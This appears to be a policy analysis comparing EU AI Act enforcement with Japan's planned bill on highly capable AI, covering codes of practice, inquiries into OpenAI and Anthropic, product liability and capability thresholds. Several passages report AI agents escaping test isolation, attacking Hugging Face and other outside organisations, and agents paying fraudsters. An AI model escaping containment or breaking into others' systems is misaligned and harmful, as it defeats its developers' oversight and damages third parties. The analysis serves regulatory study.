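Much of the detail is in texts outside the Act that are easier to change. The Commission can alter some parts without a new law through delegated acts, which are binding rules it adopts under powers the Act gives it. It can use them to change the computing threshold for systemic risk or add high-risk uses to existing areas. It must also use them to write AI requirements for machinery, which should apply by August 2028, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

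Standards describe technical ways to meet the high-risk requirements. They are written by European standards bodies, whose members come largely from industry. These bodies expected to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. This process also struggles to keep pace. Security researchers published detailed surveys of attacks on agents, but Nannini and colleagues report that these came too late for the working draft on cybersecurity. Similarly, in Japan, an OECD report on agents came out too late to shape version 1.2 of the guidelines.

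The Commission also publishes non-binding guidelines on how it interprets the law. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, those on transparency are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the rules. The Commission published the transparency guidelines on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the duties began. Its page on agents still describes its views as "only preliminary". ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) reported an update to the page in May 2026, 16 months after Operator's release. EU officials have therefore been no quicker than the Japanese ministries to address agents in general, and they have given less practical advice.

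The code of practice is the closest European equivalent to Japan's guidelines. Independent experts led the drafting, which took nine months and involved more than a thousand people and organisations. Signing is voluntary, and officials can have the code revised without amending the Act. Its 24 signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta has refused to sign.

The code is often worded as openly as the Japanese guidelines. Developers choose safeguards they consider "appropriate", much as companies in Japan take "reasonable measures". The code mentions ways to identify agents and monitor incidents, but does not require them. Critics also worried that industry had too much influence. Gardhouse and colleagues cite concerns that leading US developers had privileged access near the end of the drafting. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the EU's technology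 chief, warned that it would be undemocratic to use the code to narrow a law that elected legislators had agreed on.

But a company that rejects the code still has to meet the Act's requirements. If Meta's models reach the systemic-risk level, Meta must show in some other way that it assesses and reduces their risks. A Japanese company that rejects the AI Guidelines for Business only has to follow general law. This is the main difference between the two systems, since both rely heavily on flexible, voluntary texts that industry helped to write.

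### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission gained its enforcement powers 20 days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended. It can now investigate developers of general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). It can also evaluate models itself and restrict or withdraw them from the EU market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

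By late August the Commission had sent its first requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) links the requests to hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic had disclosed that its model Claude got onto the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

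OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models, found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays a Euronews report. The first requests to developers generally covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

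Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission itself says only that it is assessing the replies. No company has paid a fine or received a formal finding in these cases. But the Commission has already requested information under a power that Japan lacks, and a developer that withholds information or gives false answers risks a fine. By contrast, OpenAI decided what METR's investigators could examine after the Hugging Face attack.

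The Act may not apply to these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents, since they happened during tests. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the planned cases think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this may not rule out OpenAI's tests, because OpenAI intended to test its agents in isolation and they reached real systems against its wishes. The distinction between isolated and real-world testing was already unclear in other fields. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, an article for the health sector, warns that developers might get around the rules by adding live data to a simulated environment. OpenAI was also testing several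 models and described only one as solely for internal research, so the exemption might cover only some of them.

The Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models before selling them in the EU, partly to find out whether they can carry out cyberattacks. If the exemption covers those evaluations completely, as the lawyers read it, a developer must run dangerous tests but has no duty under the Act to run them safely. Oddly, a company would then be responsible under the Act for an agent that escaped from a customer's office but not for one that escaped from its own laboratory. The exemption makes sense for a university team with a small experimental model, but less sense for a company running hundreds of agents that can break into other people's computers.

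Enforcement also takes experts. The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, gives a total of 140, of whom only 40 worked on AI safety. The experts who led the work on the code wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. In July, Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that the EU aimed to have more capacity to evaluate models by 2027.

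Supervision of agents is also split. The AI Office oversees an agent if the same company developed both the agent and its model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and finance. National authorities generally oversee the rest. The AI Office would therefore normally oversee OpenAI's own agents. A national authority would oversee HubSpot's, although the AI Office would remain responsible for the OpenAI models they use. Officials from several countries might have to work together to investigate one mistaken email.

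### Compensation for victims

People harmed by an agent cannot sue under the Act. They can complain to a national authority or use other laws. The most important new one is the revised Product Liability Directive, which explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Each EU country must write the Directive into national law.

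Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A maker can also be liable for a defect it introduces in a later update. These rules deal with two weaknesses of Japanese law, which excludes standalone software and leaves the treatment of updates unsettled.

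However, the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data that they do not use for work. It would cover someone whose agent deleted their family photographs, but not the shopper with forty boxes of printer paper, the traveller with the uncancelled hotel room or the inn that turned guests away, because all three lost only money.

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with more of these cases. It covered claims based on fault, such as carelessness, and would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to what the AI did. The inn might have benefited from that presumption, though a booking agent is unlikely to be high-risk. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal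 because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims like the inn's therefore still depend on each country's own law, as they depend on the Civil Code in Japan.

### Cost and innovation

Critics, including Habuka, say the Act burdens companies that have harmed nobody. In 2021 the Commission estimated that a provider would spend about €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus up to €7,500 on verification. Five years later, EU legislators accepted in the Omnibus that the burden was heavier than expected. They also softened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, partly because of the work it created for smaller companies.

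Some of the cost comes from uncertainty. In a study that Gardhouse and colleagues cite, experts examined 106 uses of AI and could not conclusively classify nearly 40 percent of them. The study dates from March 2023, before lawmakers settled the final text, but similar doubts remain. For example, it is unclear whether an agent that trains a company's employees counts as an educational use. A start-up with such a product may have to pay a lawyer just to find out which rules apply.

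Supporters can reply that the delays caused much of this burden. A company can comply more cheaply when it has a finished standard to follow, but the EU asked companies to prepare before the standards existed. Most providers also assess their own systems and don't need a regulator's approval before selling them. The high-risk duties have not yet applied, so nobody can measure their effect on innovation, although some companies may have held products back in anticipation. The postponement gives companies more time, but people who apply for jobs through an AI recruitment agent have to wait longer for protection.

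The cost objection is much weaker for the duties on the most capable models, because these fall on a few developers, most of which can afford to test their models and answer officials' questions. A shop that uses an agent to order stock doesn't have to evaluate the model behind it.

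## Japan's plan to add binding duties and penalties

Japan plans to make a similar distinction between the few companies that provide the most capable AI and the many that use it. Under the bill that a government panel outlined on 27 November 2026, providers of highly capable AI would have to take safety measures and report serious incidents. Other companies would stay under the voluntary guidelines and existing law. The government could punish the providers covered by the bill only for failing to report or for disobeying an order, not directly for carelessness.

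### Thirty days from first meeting to outline

The Cabinet Office's working group on AI law has seven members: three professors, two lawyers, the head of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of the business federation Keidanren. None represents consumers. At the first meeting, on 28 October, members discussed what the AI Promotion Act could not do. By the second, on 11 November, the secretariat had turned their comments into a four-part draft, and the group heard from six companies that day. On 18 November the group considered a fuller outline by circulating the document instead of meeting, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported. The panel outlined the bill on 27 November.

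Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had already told an international conference on AI security on 9 November that Japan would re-examine the AI Promotion Act and related rules. The government wanted to publish its full plan by the end of the year, according to a Kyodo News report relayed by the Chinese technology site IT Home. According to *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), the bill should go to the ordinary Diet session of 2027, which usually opens in mid-January.

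### Which AI and which risks

On 11 November the secretariat divided AI into systems above a certain level of capability and all others, and divided risks into a few specific ones and the rest. It saw a strong need for binding law only where highly capable systems pose those specific risks. It left the other three combinations to guidelines and existing law.

The specific risks are that people will use AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and that AI will behave in unexpected ways that seriously disrupt society. The EU's code of practice lists much the same three risks, plus harmful manipulation.

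The working group justified this narrow scope by arguing that Japan should not regulate the development or use of AI as such. It saw no need to change the national policy of promoting AI, and wanted new duties only where existing law could not handle a risk or where the harm could be unusually large. A financial regulator already oversees a bank's AI agent, but no Japanese regulator is clearly responsible for a model that can find security flaws in all kinds of software.

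Two tests would decide which companies have the new duties. The first is whether a company's AI is capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm. The working group may exempt single-purpose, low-risk AI. The second is whether people in Japan use the service to a certain extent. The group wrote that the law should naturally cover foreign providers that meet this test. Faisal names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek as likely to be covered, and reports that the government would formally designate companies.

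The working group chose the second test partly so that companies can tell whether the law applies to them. The test is fair to a foreign start-up with a handful of Japanese customers, but the number of users is a poor measure of danger. A criminal abroad could use a model with no Japanese users to attack a hospital in Nagoya. A developer might also give its most dangerous model to only a few selected customers.

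### From safety duty to penalty

The bill starts with a duty to take safety measures. According to Kyodo News, as relayed by IT Home, providers would have to make their AI refuse questions about topics such as cyberattack methods or making biological weapons. They would also have to prevent it from unexpectedly breaking into other companies' servers. Faisal adds that providers of AI with offensive hacking abilities would have to verify their users. These duties mostly set goals, and companies would presumably have some freedom in how they meet them. METI's study group wanted this kind of law above the guidelines.

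A provider would also have to tell the government when its AI causes serious harm and answer government requests for information. The working group considered it essential that officials can get information quickly when serious harm has occurred or may occur. Such access would close the gap in Article 16 for harm that has not yet happened.

But officials would still need a reason to ask. Under the outline, OpenAI would probably not have had to report its test agents' message board, because it had not yet harmed anyone. A duty to report near-misses would have been more useful here than the duty to report serious harm.

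If the government finds a provider's safety measures inadequate, it first recommends improvements. If the provider ignores the recommendation, the government can order it to act. The provider faces punishment only if it disobeys the order. The working group calls this an indirect penalty.

A good argument for indirect penalties is that nobody yet knows exactly which precautions make an agent safe, so a law that punished every inadequate measure would penalise some companies for honest mistakes. With an indirect penalty, officials have to explain what they want before they can penalise a company. This approach also fits the study group's idea of punishing companies that refuse to cooperate.

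However, a company could save money on safety for years, fix the problem when the government complains, and pay no penalty. The study group had proposed strict liability and heavy fines to prevent this. The outline has no equivalent, so a provider that cooperates after a foreseeable accident would face only ordinary claims for compensation.

The new duty might strengthen those claims, because a victim could cite a breach of it as grounds for presuming negligence, even if the government had never penalised the provider. It is unclear whether judges would accept this argument, and the victim would still have to find out about the breach.

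Another weakness is speed. A recommendation followed by an order would hardly fit into the four days that the break-in at Hugging Face lasted. At the first meeting, the members also discussed emergency orders and direct penalties where public safety is at stake. The outline of 18 November ruled out direct penalties for how companies develop or use AI, and its list of five items for the law does not mention emergency orders.

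### How large the penalties would be

Faisal reports a maximum fine of ¥100 million, about $628,000, for businesses that disobey orders, and up to a year in prison for individuals. These figures are uncertain because Jiji Press and Kyodo News reported the same sequence of recommendation, order and penalty without giving amounts, and the working group had left the kind and size of the penalties undecided on 18 November.

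If the ¥100 million figure is right, the fine would be small for the companies most likely to pay it. A company with annual sales of ¥1 trillion takes in that much in less than an hour. The EU's maximum fine rises with worldwide turnover, so it can still deter a company of any size.

Prison could worry executives more, at least those who live in Japan or travel there. Faisal also reports that officials could inspect a company's premises, punish false reports and publicly name companies that ignore recommendations or orders. A bank or a ministry would probably hesitate to buy an agent from a company the government had named, and losing a few such customers could cost a provider far more than ¥100 million.

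### A frontier model and a small firm's agent

Suppose a developer has millions of users in Japan, and agents running on its best model break into a Japanese manufacturer's servers. The bill would cover this case because the developer's AI is capable and widely used, and Kyodo News lists such intrusions among the things providers would have to prevent. The developer would have to report the incident if the harm was serious, and the government could recommend or order better safeguards.

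It is less clear what would happen if agents escaped from an internal test, as they did at OpenAI. On 11 November the secretariat had not yet worked out how to regulate research, development and the provision of services. The outline from a week later refers to "AI service providers". OpenAI is one, but it did not sell all the models it was testing. A law limited to the services a company sells would not cover some of the conduct that alarmed governments in July.

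The EU has the same problem because of its exemption for research and testing. Japan's government has not finished its bill, so it could still avoid the problem by applying the safety duty to internal tests of any model above the capability threshold, whether or not the developer sells the model.

Suppose a ten-person software firm in Osaka sells the purchasing agent from the earlier example, which runs on a large developer's model, and the agent sends ¥3 million to a fraudster. The bill would not cover this, because payment fraud against one customer is not among the specific risks and the firm only builds someone else's AI into its product. The working group thought the provider of the underlying AI should normally take the safety measures, and urged caution about placing the same duties on companies further down the supply chain.

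| Case | Would the new duties apply? |
|---|---|
| Agents on a widely used frontier model break into a Japanese company's servers | Yes, to the model's provider |
| The provider's agents do the same during an internal test | Unclear |
| A small firm's agent, built on a covered model, breaks into a server | To the model's provider, but probably not to the small firm |
| A small firm's agent pays a fraudster | No |
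| A small firm's agent, built on a freely downloaded model, breaks into a server | Unclear |

Starting with the model's provider makes sense because it can train the model once to refuse an attack, while thousands of small firms would each struggle to add that safeguard. But each small firm decides what its agent can access, and the provider may not know if a firm lets the agent run commands on a customer's network or edit bank details. The firm would have only the voluntary guidelines for those decisions.

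The working group would exempt firms that build on AI whose safety the law already ensures. This reasoning doesn't cover the last case in the table, where the model's developer is unknown or never had to follow Japanese law. No company further up the supply chain has then taken on the duty, so the bill would have to make the small firm responsible, or nobody would be.

### What the companies asked for

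The Cabinet Office asked the six companies about the risks of AI, their safety work and the rules they thought necessary. Three were Japanese (NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions) and three American (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI). Sakana AI and OpenAI kept their presentations confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI, whose agents had attacked Hugging Face four months earlier, supported binding duties.

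Anthropic told the group that voluntary efforts by developers were insufficient. It supported clear rules and government oversight only for developers of the most advanced models. These would include binding duties to report serious incidents and to publish or submit a risk report every six months. It also wanted one model evaluation and one report to be valid in every country, and asked Japan to count reports under the Hiroshima Process towards the legal duty.

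Google was more cautious, warning against a rigid approach and asking the government not to impose duties that apply before a company releases its AI. It argued that any duty to report incidents should fit with the existing system for cyber incidents and cover only cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. It also wanted safety standards to apply to all companies, whatever their size or country and whether or not they publish their models.

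SB Intuitions, a SoftBank group company, asked officials to request only the information they need and to protect trade secrets. It also warned that domestic companies would carry most of the burden if the law did not work equally well against foreign ones.

The outline gives the companies much of what they asked for. The working group wants to align the rules with those abroad, protect trade secrets, avoid duplicate reports and cover foreign services. Avoiding duplicate reports may also help officials, who could learn more from one good report than from five forms.

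Two of the companies' requests matter more for safety. Google's proposed limit on incident reports would exclude attacks that failed or whose victims were overseas, although Japanese officials could learn a lot from both. The regular risk reports Anthropic proposes would give officials information before an accident. The outline's five items include reports after serious harm and reports on request, but no regular ones.

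### Thresholds, open models and foreign companies

The capability threshold may be the hardest part of the bill to write. The secretariat showed members the EU and California thresholds, which are based on the amount of computing used to train a model. One member objected that the computing needed to reach a given capability will fall, and said the law should also measure what models can do. If that amount fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today could be matched two years later with about 10^24, and a fixed threshold of 10^25 would not cover the newer model.

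Testing capabilities directly avoids this problem but requires experts. The bill would give AISI a larger role, and Faisal reports that AISI would assess how capable a company's AI is and whether its safeguards are adequate. AISI would need access to models to do this well, and the working group had not settled how much to expand its role. Companies would also want to know the result early. Another member warned that businesses hold back when they cannot tell whether a law applies to them.

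Open-weight models, which a developer publishes for anyone to download and run, are even harder to regulate. The members raised the problem of models whose developer nobody can identify. Even when the government knows who the developer is, an order comes too late once people have downloaded the model, because they can run it on their own computers and may remove its safeguards. The government could probably do more by helping hospitals and companies fix security flaws before attackers find them.

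Some members doubted that Japan could enforce the law abroad. If it could not, they said, only Japanese companies would bear the burden. Enforcement would be easier against Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have businesses in Japan and customers they would not want to lose. A developer with no office or assets there could ignore a fine, much as X at first ignored the request about Grok. It is also unclear whether Japan could order a model removed from its market, as the European Commission can in the EU.

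### Fewer rules for other uses

While one panel prepares new duties, the government's Regulatory Reform Promotion Council is trying to remove existing rules that hinder AI and self-driving vehicles. It has begun discussions and plans to make recommendations around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*. Takaichi asked the council to help companies take on new challenges.

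A separate council on AI and digital reform first met on 22 October and is due to produce interim findings at the end of 2026. Its members asked the government to clarify who is bound by a contract that an AI agent makes, and which body should lead on regulation. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Minutes of the AI Reform Council's First Meeting* (2026) also records a request for money to help local governments adopt AI. Clear rules on contracts would help the small firm in Osaka and its customers far more than the new safety duties would.

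Akihisa Shiozaki, the Cabinet Office's state minister, told the working group that a simple debate over stricter or looser regulation was no longer adequate. A government can sensibly restrict a few dangerous models while also making it easier for a clinic to use an appointment assistant.

But some old rules may protect people even though they don't mention AI. Requiring a qualified person to inspect equipment or sign a form can slow an agent down, but it may also be the only time anyone checks the agent's work. Before removing such a rule, officials should ask whether another check would replace it, because the voluntary guidelines would be a weak substitute.

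### Did voluntary governance fail or did the review work?

The main evidence that soft law failed in Japan is that some companies refused to cooperate with the state's investigations. If a company can decline to answer, officials can't rely on correcting problems after harm occurs in the cases where they most need information. The government's plan to impose binding duties on the most capable AI, where a mistake could do the most damage, also suggests that soft law fell short.

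Still, the working group kept voluntary rules for most companies and most risks, so the outline does not show that they failed everywhere. A law might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The EU's duties on the most capable models had applied for eleven months by then, although the Commission could not yet enforce them.

The case for agile governance starts with the AI Promotion Act's supplementary provisions, which require the government to review how the law is working and take any necessary measures. The government had planned to keep studying the question even before the Diet passed the Act. In a February 2025 interim report, its advisers recommended that it continue studying the system to deal with future risks. The panel outlined the bill about 15 months after the Act took full effect, and limited the new duties to the area where it saw a clear need.

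Agile governance requires a government to learn from its own monitoring, but Japan learned only one of the outline's reasons for the plan this way. Officials found during their own investigations that companies could refuse to cooperate. The other reasons were growing concern since 2026 about AI-assisted attacks and unexpected behaviour, and the laws of California and the EU. Any government could have learned of these without a review cycle.

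In its February 2024 *Draft on Legal Governance to Promote Responsible AI*, a group working with the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had already asked whether the most capable models needed legal regulation. Three of the draft's five authors, Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai, now sit on the seven-member working group. The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act, without penalties, more than a year after the group raised the question.

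Defenders can argue that waiting was reasonable for detailed safety duties, but that argument does not apply to the power to demand information. In 2024, few people could have described how hundreds of agents might attack a company together, so a safety duty written then might have missed the problem. Officials who don't know what will go wrong have even more reason to question companies that might know. A duty to answer would have placed little burden on a cooperative company in 2025, and the Diet could have imposed it without predicting anything about agents.

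The review clause worked as intended, but much of what it produced was already in METI's 2021 design. The 15 months also cover only the time taken to reach an outline. If the Diet passes the bill in mid-2027, it will have taken two years to give the government the power to compel answers, which could have been in the original Act.
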